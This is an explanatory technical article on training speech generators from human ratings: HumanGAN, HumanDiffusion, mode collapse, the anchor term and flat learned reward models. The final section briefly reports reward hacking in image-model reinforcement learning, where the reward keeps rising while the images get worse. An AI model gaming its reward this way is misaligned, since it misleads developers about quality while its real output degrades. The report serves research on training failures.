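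Over the four rounds, the outputs moved from less acceptable regions to more acceptable ones. Acceptability also rose for outputs made from new random numbers not used in training, so the generator hadn't just memorised improvements to 100 particular sounds. The experiment shows that the estimated gradient works when the outputs start close enough to the acceptable region. Fujii and colleagues report that the gradient vanishes when the outputs start far away, but they list this as a limitation found in practice and don't show a failed run.

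They used the map to choose the starting point, though never to calculate a training update. The map is very nearly what training is supposed to find, so anyone who has it could sample acceptable vowels from it directly, without the generator.

The map is also feasible only because there are two dimensions. With ten grid points per dimension and five ratings per point, two dimensions require 500 ratings and ten dimensions require 50 billion. Redrawing the parameters has a similar limit. A random network with two outputs will sometimes land in a good region, but one that has to produce whole recordings will almost always produce noise.

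Knowing roughly where acceptable vowels lie might be enough. The recordings show where some of them are, so a developer could first train the generator to imitate the recordings, then use listeners' answers to widen its range. This approach relies on real data, which HumanGAN's objective was designed to do without.

HumanACGAN extended the method to a generator that makes a chosen vowel, either /i/ or /e/. For each pair of sounds, listeners judged which was more natural and which sounded more like the requested vowel. The training update adds the two estimated gradients, with double weight on the gradient for the vowel's identity. Ueda and colleagues used 50 outputs, five shifts and four rounds, for a total of 1,000 pairs and 2,000 answers. Both naturalness and match to the vowel improved.

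The second question doesn't help raters compare sounds in the floor region, because two bursts of static are as hard to compare for their resemblance to /i/ as for naturalness. Ueda and colleagues state that the gradient still vanishes, and they again measured acceptability first and redrew the generator until its starting outputs fitted those measurements. This time the starting outputs also had to extend into the other vowel's region, so that the experiment could test whether training separated the two.

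### Mode collapse

HumanGAN can also fail through mode collapse, even when the ratings are perfectly informative. In mode collapse, a generator produces only a narrow set of highly rated outputs instead of the full acceptable range. According to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), complete collapse is rare in ordinary GANs but partial collapse is common, for example when a generator makes many images of the same dog.

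In HumanGAN, collapse follows from the objective. On the example hill, a generator that reproduces the human-acceptable distribution exactly has an average acceptability of 0.71, because that distribution includes some mediocre sounds. If the generator halves the spread of its outputs, the average rises to 0.89. If it makes the single best sound every time, the average is 1. Maximising total acceptability therefore moves the generator away from the distribution it is meant to learn. Rising acceptability, which both experiments report, is not enough on its own to show that a generator covers the acceptable range.

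*Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) proves that the best generator against a fixed judge turns every input into whichever output the judge rates most highly. In an ordinary GAN, the judging network keeps learning and can start rejecting an output that it sees too often. HumanGAN's listeners cannot do this, because they hear only two sounds at a time and cannot tell whether the generator makes anything else.

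Fujii and colleagues observed collapse when the initial outputs were close to the most acceptable sound, and vanishing gradients when they were far from anything acceptable, so training has to start between the two. In the HumanDiffusion paper, Ueda and colleagues add that someone must also stop HumanGAN's training before it converges. The estimated gradient doesn't help them decide when, because listeners answer "equal" both for two sounds on either side of the most acceptable one and for two sounds far from anything acceptable.

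The same fault affects current reinforcement learning. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that as the penalty for leaving the reference policy shrinks to zero, the optimal image generator makes only the image with the highest reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) traces the problem to the way a policy learns from its own samples. Common outcomes get larger updates because they are sampled more often, so when two outcomes tie for best, the policy increasingly favors the more common one.

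Their remedy is to divide each reward by the outcome's current probability. At equilibrium, the policy then produces each outcome in proportion to its reward, and the human-acceptable distribution is likewise proportional to D(x). On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good peaks, standard training settled on one peak, while the corrected version found all four. The method estimates probabilities by counting repeated outcomes, which doesn't work for sounds that vary continuously and never repeat exactly. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) has the same goal for continuous outputs.

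Either correction could address HumanGAN's mode collapse, but neither would restore a vanished gradient. If every output in a batch is rated zero, dividing each rating by the output's probability still gives zero.

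## How does HumanDiffusion add a pull toward real data?

Every sound that HumanDiffusion plays to listeners is a recording plus a random displacement, so reversing the displacement always leads back to the recording. HumanDiffusion adds a small vector in that direction to the gradient estimated from the listeners' answers. In the floor region, where the answers show no gradient, only the added vector remains.

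HumanDiffusion also has no generator to train. It collects all its ratings first, fits a network that gives the log-gradient at any point on the vowel map, and then draws sounds by Langevin sampling. HumanGAN, by contrast, plays its generator's latest outputs to listeners in every round.

### Choosing the sounds

Ueda and colleagues took 100 recordings, each a point xₙ on the map. Around each one they drew three new points from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, which gave 300 points. The recordings have a standard deviation of 1, so the new points are spread about ten times as widely as the data. For each new point x̂, they drew 20 random shifts Δ with a standard deviation of 1, and listeners rated both x̂ + Δ and x̂ − Δ on the slider from 0 to 1. That makes 6,000 pairs and 12,000 ratings, or 80 per listener if the 150 listeners shared the pairs equally and each pair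 was heard once.

Most of the ratings were of terrible sounds. If the recordings follow a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction, only about 12% of the scattered points land within five units of the centre, and beyond roughly that distance the listeners' answers showed almost no slope. A narrower scatter would have wasted fewer ratings, but the network would have had to extrapolate further out.

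Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, present a more recent method that keeps its candidates closer to the target. It learns which values an expert considers likely by asking which of two candidates is more plausible. In tests with more than four dimensions, they drew the candidates from a distribution centred on the target, with three times its variance. They explain that if the candidates were evenly spread, both in a pair would usually fall where the density is low, so the method couldn't learn the density well. By comparison, HumanDiffusion's scatter has 25 times the variance of the example hill D(x) = exp(−x²/8).

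Their experts were simulations, apart from one language model. The simulated experts compare log densities, with some random error, so they don't have the listeners' difficulty with bad items. On the example hill, such an expert would correctly prefer x = 9 to x = 11 in 99.8% of trials, whereas a listener would probably set both sliders to zero. So a judge needs to hear some good items even if they can rank very bad ones.

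### Estimating the height and the slope

HumanDiffusion estimates the slope of D(x) from paired perturbations, as HumanGAN does, but it also needs the height D(x̂). The average of each pair's two ratings gives one estimate of the height, so each scattered point has 20 estimates.

The mean, which is the obvious way to combine the estimates, is biased near the ends of the scale. Careless ratings can only raise it when the true value is close to 0, and can only lower it when the true value is close to 1. Suppose that 17 of the 20 estimates for a burst of static are 0 and the other three are 0.5. The mean is 0.075, although most listeners found the sound completely unnatural.

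Ueda and colleagues therefore use the most common value. Hardly any two values from a continuous slider match exactly, so they use kernel density estimation. They place a small smooth bump over each of the 20 values, add the bumps together and find the highest point. For the burst of static, that point is close to 0. In preliminary experiments, sampling did not converge when they used the mean.

The most common value has another advantage, which the paper doesn't mention. Listeners rate only sounds on either side of x̂, never x̂ itself. On the example hill at x = 5, the true height is 0.044, but even perfect ratings would give a mean of 0.073, because moving towards the hill raises acceptability more than moving away lowers it. Small shifts are the most common, and their averages cluster just above 0.044, so the most common value is closer to the true height than the mean is.

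The drawback is that the most common value can jump when listeners disagree. If 11 estimates are near 0.9 and nine are near 0.1, the most common value is about 0.9. If two of the high estimates became low ones, it would drop to about 0.1, while the mean would fall by only 0.08. The procedure still averages the differences between ratings to get the slope, so it divides an average slope by a most common height.

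Harrison and colleagues tried both ways of pooling slider answers. In their colour experiment, passing on the mean of ten answers at each step gave colours that new raters judged better matches. A mean causes less trouble there because raters use the slider to choose a colour rather than grade one, so a terrible starting colour doesn't push everyone's answers to the same end.

### The anchor term

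The next step changes the estimated slope at each scattered point. The paper prints the rule as

∇D(x̂) ← ∇D(x̂) + b(x̂ − xₙ)

where xₙ is the recording that x̂ came from and b is the anchor strength. The added part is the anchor term. Ueda and colleagues justify it by assuming that real recordings never sound very poor, so moving towards one should improve a terrible sound.

However, the arrow x̂ − xₙ runs from the recording to the scattered point. A positive b would push sounds away from the recordings, so b must be negative to produce the pull towards them that the paper describes and plots. The paper gives no value for b, so anyone repeating the experiment must also choose its size.

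The term pulls x̂ toward a recording with a strength proportional to the distance between them. Ueda and colleagues describe it as bringing the gradient at x̂ closer to the gradient of the real data, but the formula uses only the recording's position, not a gradient measured there.

To show how this works on the example hill, we place a single recording at the top, so xₙ = 0, and set b = −0.01. The paper has no example of this kind, so the numbers below follow from the formula for the hill.

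| x | Slope of D | Slope with the anchor term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.221 | −0.231 |
| 5 | −0.055 | −0.105 |
| 10 | −0.000009 | −0.100 |

At x = 1, the anchor term makes the slope less than 5% steeper, so almost all of the slope comes from the listeners' answers. At x = 10, nearly all of it comes from the anchor term.

### Fitting a network and dividing

Ueda and colleagues then fit a network to the heights and the adjusted slopes. The network takes the two coordinates of a point and returns the height and the two components of the slope there. A function at the output keeps the height between 0 and 1. The fitted network can estimate these values anywhere on the map without more listener ratings.

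The paper is inconsistent about what the slope outputs should match. The text gives the slope of D, but the printed training formula gives the log-gradient, which is already divided by D. Dividing again would make no sense, so the formula is probably a misprint. A third passage suggests that the network learns from the result of the division. The rest of this example assumes that the network fits the height and slope separately and that the division comes afterwards.

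Because of the division, the pull in the floor region depends heavily on the height. At x = 10, the adjusted slope is −0.1 whatever the height, but the log-gradient varies enormously:

| Estimated height at x = 10 | Log-gradient with the anchor term |
|---|---|
| 0.000004 (the true height) | −27,000 |
| 0.001 | −100 |
| 0.01 | −10 |
| 0.05 | −2 |

The true log-gradient of the hill at this point is −2.5. Raters cannot distinguish the first three heights with a slider, and training does little to correct the network's errors on them. Training minimises squared errors, so predicting 0.01 when the true height is 0.001 adds only 0.00008 to the total, even though it changes the pull tenfold. Predicting 0.7 when the true height is 0.8 adds 0.01.

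If the network learned from the divided values instead, its targets would be about −0.26 at x = 1 and −27,000 at x = 10, and errors in the floor region would far outweigh errors elsewhere.

Mikkola and colleagues use comparisons instead of ratings, but in their method, as in HumanDiffusion, the direction of the pull is easier to learn than its strength. They learn the log-gradient of the distribution of winners, the candidates the expert preferred. They prove that the log-gradient of the expert's belief points the same way and differs only by a factor that varies with location. To estimate that factor, they fit a second network to the ratio of the densities at two points. They report that this estimate is sensitive to the network's settings, because comparisons do little to determine the density's overall scale and tails.

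### Where would the samples end up?

With perfect heights and slopes, we can calculate the distribution that Langevin sampling aims for. Dividing the adjusted slope by D gives

−x/4 − 0.01x · exp(x²/8)

This is the gradient of −x²/8 − 0.04 · exp(x²/8), which is the same as log D − 0.04/D. The samples would therefore follow a distribution proportional to

D(x) · exp(−0.04 / D(x))

The second factor barely changes where D is large and quickly approaches zero once D falls below 0.04, at about x = 5. It is 92% of its peak value at x = 3, 42% at x = 5, 3% at x = 6 and about one hundred-millionth of the peak at x = 7. The anchor term therefore acts as a soft cut-off that leaves most of the acceptable range alone and removes the floor region.

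The position of the cut-off depends on the anchor strength. On this hill, it lies where D equals four times the size of b.

| Size of b | Cut-off | Standard deviation of the samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2.00 |
| 0.001 | 6.6 | 1.97 |
| 0.01 | 5.1 | 1.84 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.46 |

A hundredfold increase in b moves the cut-off by only four units, so a developer doesn't need to choose b very precisely. But the setting in the last row removes sounds that many people accept, since acceptability is still 0.4 at x = 2.7.

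Real ratings give a different result because the measured height doesn't keep falling. If careless clicks hold it at a constant f throughout the floor region, the log-gradient there is −|b|x/f, which is that of a normal distribution with variance f/|b|. With |b| = 0.01 and f = 0.05, the variance is 5, so the samples' tails are wider than the hill's, which has a variance of 4. With f = 0.001, the variance is 0.1, and the pull becomes very strong.

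For the burst of static described earlier, the mean rating gives f = 0.075 and the most common rating gives a value near zero. This may partly explain why sampling converged with the most common rating but not with the mean. The paper doesn't say whether the runs that used the mean included the anchor term.

An extremely small height also causes problems. With the step size of 0.1 used in earlier examples, a log-gradient of −27,000 would move a sound from x = 10 to x = −124 in one step. The pull is even stronger there, so the next step would move the sound even further. Some error in the measured height therefore happens to protect the sampler.

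### Sampling with and without the pull

Ueda and colleagues drew 200 starting points from the distribution of the recordings and applied 100,000 Langevin steps to each. Every sound starts well inside the acceptable range, but the random jolts will carry some of them out. If D were a round two-dimensional version of the example hill, a sampler that followed it exactly would have about 4% of its samples more than five units from the centre at any time.

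Without the anchor term, the estimated slope in the floor region is zero, and so is the log-gradient. The samples there move only by random noise, so they are no more likely to move toward the hill than away from it.

Running the procedure for longer doesn't help. Where the log-gradient is zero, the density is constant. If the network is right within five units of the centre and gives zero beyond, it therefore describes a density that stays at 4.4% of its peak value at any greater distance. On an unlimited map, the total is infinite, so this isn't a probability distribution and the samples have nothing to converge to. Even if the two-dimensional map ended 14 units from the centre, the samples would eventually spend half their time in the flat region beyond five units. This fits the preliminary experiments, in which sampling without the anchor term failed to converge.

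The paper's sampling settings also seem inconsistent with its results. It gives a step size of ε = 0.0001, and the printed rule adds noise equal to ε times a standard normal draw at each step. Over 100,000 steps, this noise would typically move a sample by only 0.03, yet the final samples had a standard deviation of about 3. The mismatch is probably due to notation. In *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, the noise is the square root of ε times a normal draw, which would typically move a sample by about 3.2 with the same ε.

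### Where the anchor term comes from

HumanDiffusion takes the idea for its anchor from *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), which describes how to learn log-gradients from examples alone. That approach has its own floor region, caused by a lack of data. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* demonstrates this with points from two round clusters, centred at (−5, −5) and (5, 5). A network trained on these points learned accurate log-gradients near the clusters but not in the surrounding space, where there were almost no points.

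The remedy is to create points there by adding noise to the examples. Take an example xₙ, add normal noise with standard deviation σ to get x̂, and train the network to return

(xₙ − x̂) / σ²

This is the vector from the noisy copy back to the original, divided by the variance of the noise. The technique is called denoising score matching, where "score" means the log-gradient.

The arrows can teach the network about the density even though the same x̂ could have come from many different examples. The network receives only x̂, so it minimises its squared error by predicting the average of all the arrows that could belong to that x̂. Examples closer to x̂ count for more in the average because they are more likely to have produced x̂.

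That average is a log-gradient. Let q be the density of the noisy copies, which one obtains by placing a normal bump with standard deviation σ over each example and averaging the bumps. Differentiating the logarithm of q gives

∇ log q(x̂) = Σₙ wₙ · (xₙ − x̂) / σ²

where wₙ is the fraction of q(x̂) that comes from example n. These are exactly the weights in the network's average. Vincent (2011), in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Denoising Autoencoders*, established this equivalence for networks that learn to restore examples from noisy copies. *Generative Modeling with Denoising Auto-Encoders and Langevin Sampling* (2020) adds that with unlimited data, such a network gives an unbiased estimate of the log-gradient of the blurred distribution.

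HumanDiffusion's scattered points are noisy copies of recordings, with σ = 10. For a negative b, its anchor term is |b|(xₙ − x̂), the same arrow multiplied by a different constant. Averaged over the recordings, it therefore equals

|b| · σ² · ∇ log q(x̂)

The anchor term is therefore proportional to the log-gradient of the real data blurred with noise. With σ = 10 and |b| = 0.01, the constant |b|σ² is 1, and the anchor term is the standard training target of denoising score matching. This makes −0.01 a natural guess for the missing value of b, though the paper does not confirm it.

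The original method uses several noise levels. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* used ten, from σ = 1 down to σ = 0.01. Sampling starts with the log-gradients for the largest noise level, which extend into empty regions, and gradually moves to those for the smallest, which capture the detail of real images. A network trained with only the smallest level couldn't produce reasonable images, because its training didn't cover the regions where sampling starts.

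HumanDiffusion uses a single, very large noise level. This makes sense because the listeners supply the detail inside the acceptable range, so the recordings only have to supply a direction outside it. But this much noise blurs out nearly everything else about the recordings. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 turns recordings with a standard deviation of 1 into a cloud with a standard deviation of 10.05, compared with 10 for a single recording in the middle. The anchor term therefore shows little more than where the centre is. If the recordings formed two clusters closer together than the width of the blur, the term could pull towards the gap between them.

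HumanDiffusion also departs from the original method by adding this arrow to the slope of D, before the division. The resulting log-gradient is

∇ log D + (|b|σ² / D) · ∇ log q

so the anchor counts for more as acceptability falls. One could instead add it after the division. With perfect ratings, the samples would then follow D multiplied by a power of q, and the strength of the pull would no longer depend on the measured height. On the example hill, however, matching the true log-gradient of −2.5 at x = 10 from the anchor alone would require |b| = 0.25. The same pull would act at the top of the hill too, and would reduce the standard deviation of the samples from 2 to 1.4. HumanDiffusion's order of operations avoids most of that narrowing, at the price of relying on heights that nobody can measure well.

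In either version, the anchor term adds information about where the real data lie, but none about human judgement. A computer could calculate it for all 300 scattered points before any listener heard a sound. If the sound at x = 10 were static and the one at x = −10 were a robotic but recognisable vowel, the term would still add a slope of the same size at both points, directed towards the centre. The listeners' ratings affect the strength of the pull after the division, but not the direction of the anchor term.

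## What did the HumanDiffusion experiment show?

HumanDiffusion's samples spread about three times as widely as the real data, and listeners rated them almost as natural as the real data. Ueda and colleagues got this result for a single vowel, /a/, on a two-dimensional map, after 150 listeners had rated 6,000 pairs of sounds.

### What the listeners' answers looked like

The most direct evidence is a plot of the slopes estimated from the listeners' answers, because it depends on neither the network nor the sampler. The slopes were clearly above zero over a wider area than the real data occupy, which agrees with the acceptability map from the HumanGAN study. They were almost zero where the horizontal coordinate was beyond about ±5.

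A second plot shows the same points after Ueda and colleagues added the anchor term. The outer points now have arrows towards the real data, but the formula guarantees this however the listeners answered. The evidence that sampling needs the anchor comes from the preliminary experiments, in which sampling did not converge without it. Ueda and colleagues give no figures for those runs.

The choice of points limited how much the listeners could contribute. Few points lay within five units of the centre, so the listeners' answers had much influence on the direction at only about 35 of the 300 points, or 700 of the 6,000 pairs. Elsewhere, the training gradient came mainly from the anchor term. Only about 13 points lay within three units of the centre, where most of the real data are.

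The network trained on these points has three hidden layers of 128 units and nearly 34,000 adjustable parameters. It fitted three numbers at each of 300 points. Ueda and colleagues checked the result by looking at a plot, in which the learned gradient points towards the centre. They don't report how well the network predicts ratings at points left out of its training.

Real data can instead be used earlier, when choosing what to show people. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) reports that earlier methods of generating test images often produced pictures that participants couldn't recognise and classified almost at random. Generating the pictures with a diffusion model of handwritten digits made them look more natural and influence people's answers more. HumanDiffusion adds its pull toward real data after the listeners have answered, so it can't recover the ratings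 wasted on unrecognisable sounds.

### How wide and how natural were the samples?

Ueda and colleagues generated 200 samples, whose variances along the two axes were 9.2 and 8.9, compared with 1.0 for the real data. Each estimate has a standard error of roughly 10%, so the difference between the axes could be due to chance.

Forty people then took a listening test with 400 sounds, half generated and half from the real-data distribution. Each person rated 20 sounds, giving an average of two ratings per sound. The generated sounds had an average acceptability of 69 out of 100, against 73 for the others. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of this four-point gap would be about 1.8. The generated sounds may therefore be slightly less natural, but probably not by much.

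The two results support each other because good ratings and a wide spread are harder to achieve together than separately. A generator that made the same excellent vowel every time could easily score above 69, and random noise could easily have a variance of 9.

But even the real-data sounds in this comparison are synthesised vowels rather than ordinary recorded speech. Following the HumanGAN procedure, each test sound repeats a single five-millisecond frame 200 times to make a perfectly steady one-second vowel. The real-data set contains 200 sounds, but the original HumanGAN data came from 199 women, so Ueda and colleagues probably drew the sounds from a normal distribution matched to the recordings. The test therefore compares vowels synthesised at typical points on the map with vowels synthesised at less typical ones.

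Ueda and colleagues call their listening test a MUSHRA test, a format in which listeners normally rate several sounds side by side, including a hidden copy of a high-quality reference. *Ready to Speak* (2026) used this format for synthetic speech, and listeners passed its quality check only if they rated the reference at least 80 out of 100 on more than 16 of 20 trials. Ueda and colleagues describe neither their reference nor any such check, so it's hard to say whether an average of 73 reflects the artificial vowels or inattentive listeners.

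The generated sounds' high scores are also puzzling. The human-acceptable distribution includes mediocre sounds, so a sampler that matches it should make some. Suppose acceptability follows a bell curve that falls off equally in every direction, with a variance of 9, and is scaled so that the real-data sounds average 73. Exact samples from the human-acceptable distribution would then average only 41. A curve with a flat top and steep sides would bring the average closer to 69. Listeners may also have used the sliders differently in the two tests, since ratings of the same sound depend on what people hear alongside it. Comparing the final ratings with the network's predictions for the same sounds would help explain the high scores, but Ueda and colleagues don't report that comparison.

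### What the HumanGAN comparison isolates

Ueda and colleagues also trained a HumanGAN for 10,000 iterations. With 100 outputs and five shifts per iteration, as in the original, real listeners would have had to make five million comparisons. To avoid this, they took the slope from HumanDiffusion's fitted network.

That gradient already contained the anchor term. The generator also started from parameters chosen so that its outputs lay near the acceptable region. Even with a usable gradient and a good start, it collapsed unless the number of iterations was limited. The anchor doesn't prevent collapse, and there is no reason to expect it to, because it pulls every sound towards the middle of the map.

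HumanDiffusion used the same fitted network and did not collapse. Unlike this HumanGAN, it adds random noise, divides the network's gradient by its output to get the log-gradient, and moves sounds directly instead of training a generator. Dividing by a positive output changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so sounds that followed the log-gradient without noise would still gather at a peak. The noise is therefore the most likely reason that HumanDiffusion's samples stayed spread out.

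| | Without sampling noise | With sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| Without the anchor term | Original HumanGAN: gradient vanishes from a distant start, outputs collapse from a start near the peak | HumanDiffusion's preliminary runs: sampling does not converge |
| With the anchor term | HumanGAN baseline: outputs collapse | HumanDiffusion: variances of 9.2 and 8.9 |

The anchor term therefore gives the samples a direction to move in where the listeners' gradient has vanished, and the noise keeps them from all ending up in one place.

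The baseline is less useful for deciding which method a developer should use. Fujii and colleagues trained their much smaller generator for only four rounds. Ueda and colleagues don't report a variance or a listening-test average for their HumanGAN, so we can't compare HumanDiffusion with a HumanGAN whose training was stopped at a good point.

The HumanDiffusion paper describes its method as free of the heuristics that HumanGAN training needs. The method does remove the need to choose a stopping time, but someone still has to choose the anchor strength b and the width of the scatter. Its sampler also starts from the real-data distribution, which serves much the same purpose as HumanGAN's careful initialisation.

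### The printed settings cannot produce the reported spread

With the settings printed in the paper, the noise from all 100,000 steps adds only 0.001 to the variance, but the samples' variance rose from 1 to about 9. The gradient can't explain the rest of the increase, since it mostly points inwards.

The obvious correction is to scale the noise by the square root of ε and the gradient by ε/2, as in the earlier work on images. The noise then adds a variance of 10 over the run, which is about the right size. However, Ueda and colleagues report that the samples had converged after 10,000 steps. The table below gives the expected variance along each axis if the samples started with a variance of 1 and the target were a normal distribution with a variance of 9.

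| Sampling rule | After 10,000 steps | After 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| As printed, ε = 0.0001 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Square-root noise, ε = 0.0001 | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| Square-root noise, but no gradient at all | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| As printed, but with ε = 0.05 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

These figures are calculated from the formulas and are not results from the paper. A step size of about 0.05 would fit both the reported spread and the reported convergence. The square-root rule fits neither very well. Under that rule, random noise alone would give a variance of 11, so a reported variance of 9 could depend mostly on how long the sampler ran, which would make the main result harder to interpret.

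The reported convergence after 10,000 steps counts against that interpretation, because a random walk would have kept spreading. The mismatch is a gap in reporting and doesn't show that the experiment failed. But anyone repeating it would have to guess the sampling settings as well as b.

### Which controls are missing?

The most useful missing control is a version with the anchor term and no listeners. Its log-gradient would be roughly −|b| times the position on the map, which produces a round normal cloud with a variance of about 1/|b|. With b = −0.11, that variance is about 9 on both axes, which almost exactly matches what Ueda and colleagues report for HumanDiffusion. If the control's cloud had the same shape as HumanDiffusion's, listeners would give both the same average rating.

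Choosing −0.11 does require listeners, but only to supply one number, the width of the cloud, and a much smaller listening test could measure that. To show that 12,000 ratings achieve more, an experiment would need an acceptable region with a shape that a round cloud can't match, such as a long ridge or two separate hills.

Fujii and colleagues' acceptability map offers another way to check whether HumanDiffusion works as intended. If it does, its samples should be twice as dense where acceptability is twice as high. Ueda and colleagues do not report this comparison. The variances they report measure how far the samples spread, but a sampler could have the right variance and still miss an acceptable area on one side while producing poor sounds on the other.

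The HumanDiffusion paper also doesn't report results for different values of b. A stronger anchor narrows the samples, so the reported spread could depend noticeably on the value of b, which readers aren't given.

They also do not report starting the sampler in the floor region. The preliminary runs suggest that the anchor helps stop good sounds from drifting away, but a developer with a bad initial model would face the different task of rescuing sounds that start out as static.

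The experiment covered one vowel, although the group had already worked with /i/ and /e/ in HumanACGAN. It used only two dimensions. Fujii and colleagues (2019) and Ueda and colleagues (2023) both listed more dimensions as future work. The scatter alone would make this difficult, because with a standard deviation of 10 in each of ten dimensions, fewer than one point in four million would fall within five units of the centre.

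### Has anyone built on it?

As of December 2026, HumanDiffusion appears to have no published replication or direct extension. Shinnosuke Takamichi, one of its five authors, runs a speech research group at Keio University. Takamichi Lab's *Publications* lists HumanDiffusion under 2023 but no later paper whose title suggests a follow-up. The same is true of the lab's *人間に准ずる計算機*, a page for one of the grants that funded the work, which lists papers up to March 2026. No title in the lab's *5 papers accepted for Interspeech 2026!* (2026) suggests a follow-up either.

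Takamichi has continued to study how people judge voices, but with automatic ratings. In *Voice Conversion for Likability Control via Automated Rating of Speech Synthesis Corpora*, Suda, Takamichi and Fukayama (2025) altered voices to reach a target level of likability and asked 100 people to compare the results. For three of the four speakers, likability generally followed the target. Raising the target from −1 to 0 made a significant difference, but raising it from 0 to 1 made little difference, possibly because the voices became less natural.

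Other groups have used human judgements with more complicated speech models, though without HumanDiffusion's estimated gradients. *Giving Robots a Voice* (2024) describes earlier studies that used Gibbs Sampling with People, the slider method, to search the high-dimensional internal settings of text-to-speech models for emotional voices and voices that suit a face.

The closest later work in speech is *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Chen, Byun and colleagues, 2025). It trained a text-to-speech model on naturalness scores and included the model's original training loss in the reward, to preserve what the model could already do. Like HumanDiffusion, it combines judgements of naturalness with a pull towards the training data, but it works on full speech instead of a two-dimensional vowel. Because it tests a different algorithm,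 we can't infer from its results whether HumanDiffusion's anchor would work at that scale.

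## Do learned reward models flatten in the same way?

A reward model can be as flat as the judgements it learned from, even though it returns a precise number for every output. If people's comparisons of terrible outputs are close to coin flips, the fitted rewards for those outputs are nearly equal. A policy that produces mostly terrible outputs then learns very slowly.

### How comparisons become flat rewards

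Suppose that a share p of raters prefer output A to output B. A reward model that fits these answers as well as possible predicts a preference of exactly p, and solving the Bradley–Terry rule for the difference in reward gives

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

| Share preferring A | Fitted reward difference |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 |

If raters notice an improvement 90% of the time in decent answers but only 55% of the time in terrible ones, the fitted reward for that improvement is eleven times as large among the decent answers. Even the smaller reward takes a lot of data to learn, because a single pair of terrible answers needs about 400 comparisons before 55% is two standard errors away from 50%.

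The flatness comes from the raters, not from the formula. If people chose between outputs in proportion to their acceptability D(x), the fitted reward would be log D(x) plus a constant, which stays steep even far from the acceptable outputs. The reward flattens when raters can't tell the outputs apart or disagree about which is better.

When developers discard pairs that raters skipped, the reward model has no training data for those outputs and extrapolates from others. The scores it gives them may be flat or much too high. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes an incorrect answer that a reward model placed in the 99.8th percentile of all the responses it rated. The answer was long and gave step-by-step mathematical reasoning, but it ignored the required format. A separate check flagged it as unlike the training data.

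Reward models can also be very confident when they are wrong. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested a standard Bradley–Terry model that misranked 433 pairs, some by a margin of 20. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, that margin implies about a two-in-a-billion chance that a person would disagree. A version trained on graded preferences made 282 errors, none with a margin above 2.5, though the two models may space their rewards differently. Neither paper isolates terrible outputs, so these examples show what can go wrong with them, but not how often.

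### Why a flat reward stalls the policy

HumanGAN adjusts its generator by following the slope of acceptability from one sound to a slightly different one. Words can't be varied in such small steps, so developers usually train language models with policy gradient methods, which sample outputs and make those with above-average rewards more likely.

In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number for each possible output y, and a higher number makes that output more likely. Training changes the number at the rate

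π(y) · [r(y) − V]

where π(y) is the output's current probability and V is the policy's average reward. If every likely output has nearly the same reward, r(y) − V is close to zero for all of them. An excellent output that the policy almost never produces has a large r(y) − V but a tiny π(y), so its number hardly changes either.

Reward variance measures this flatness. It is the average squared difference between r(y) and V over the outputs the policy produces. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

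C / (reward variance)^(1/3)

The variance is that of the reward under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. C depends on the size of the gain, the maximum length of an output, the strength of the KL penalty and how strongly the network responds to changes in its parameters. If C stays the same, a thousandfold fall in reward variance makes the minimum time ten times as long.

Earlier work had shown that the gradient is small when reward variance is low, but the gradient could still have grown quickly once training started. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small too, which rules this out. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the reward model's predictions, with or without a KL penalty. The penalty doesn't help at the start of training because the policy normally begins as a copy of the reference, where the penalty and its gradient are both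 zero.

The slowdown can be much worse than the bound requires. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a bad one with reward −1 and a good one with reward 1. The rate above determines how long the policy takes to reach a 50% chance of giving the good answer.

| Initial chance of the good answer | Reward variance | Training time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 27 |
| 0.001% | 0.00004 | 25,000 |

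The variance falls about a thousandfold and the training time rises about 900-fold, not tenfold. This calculation assumes an exact gradient, but real training estimates it from a few samples. If the policy generates eight answers per prompt, at least one is good about 8% of the time in the first case and 0.008% in the second. When all eight are equally bad, their rewards don't indicate how to improve the policy.

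*MMR1* (2025) proves a complementary result, that for a basic policy gradient method the expected improvement from a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. The paper therefore favours training on prompts with varied rewards. This works if the model does well on some attempts and badly on others, but if it fails in the same way on every prompt, there are no prompts with varied rewards to choose.

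### Can developers magnify small differences?

Multiplying all rewards by ten increases their variance a hundredfold. But Razin and colleagues point out that when the true gradient is tiny, most of the estimated gradient may be noise, and multiplying the rewards enlarges the noise too. In their preliminary experiments, scaling the rewards didn't change the pattern of results.

GRPO, a popular training method, does something similar automatically. It generates a group of outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0.281, 0.282, 0.283 and 0.284 become roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, the same values that rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would produce.

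This is a problem in image generation, where reward models often give nearly equal rewards to similar images. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls the result an "illusory advantage", because the division turns tiny and possibly meaningless differences into strong training signals. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes the same problem with CLIP and HPS-v2.1, two widely used image reward models. The reward keeps rising while the images get worse (reward hacking).

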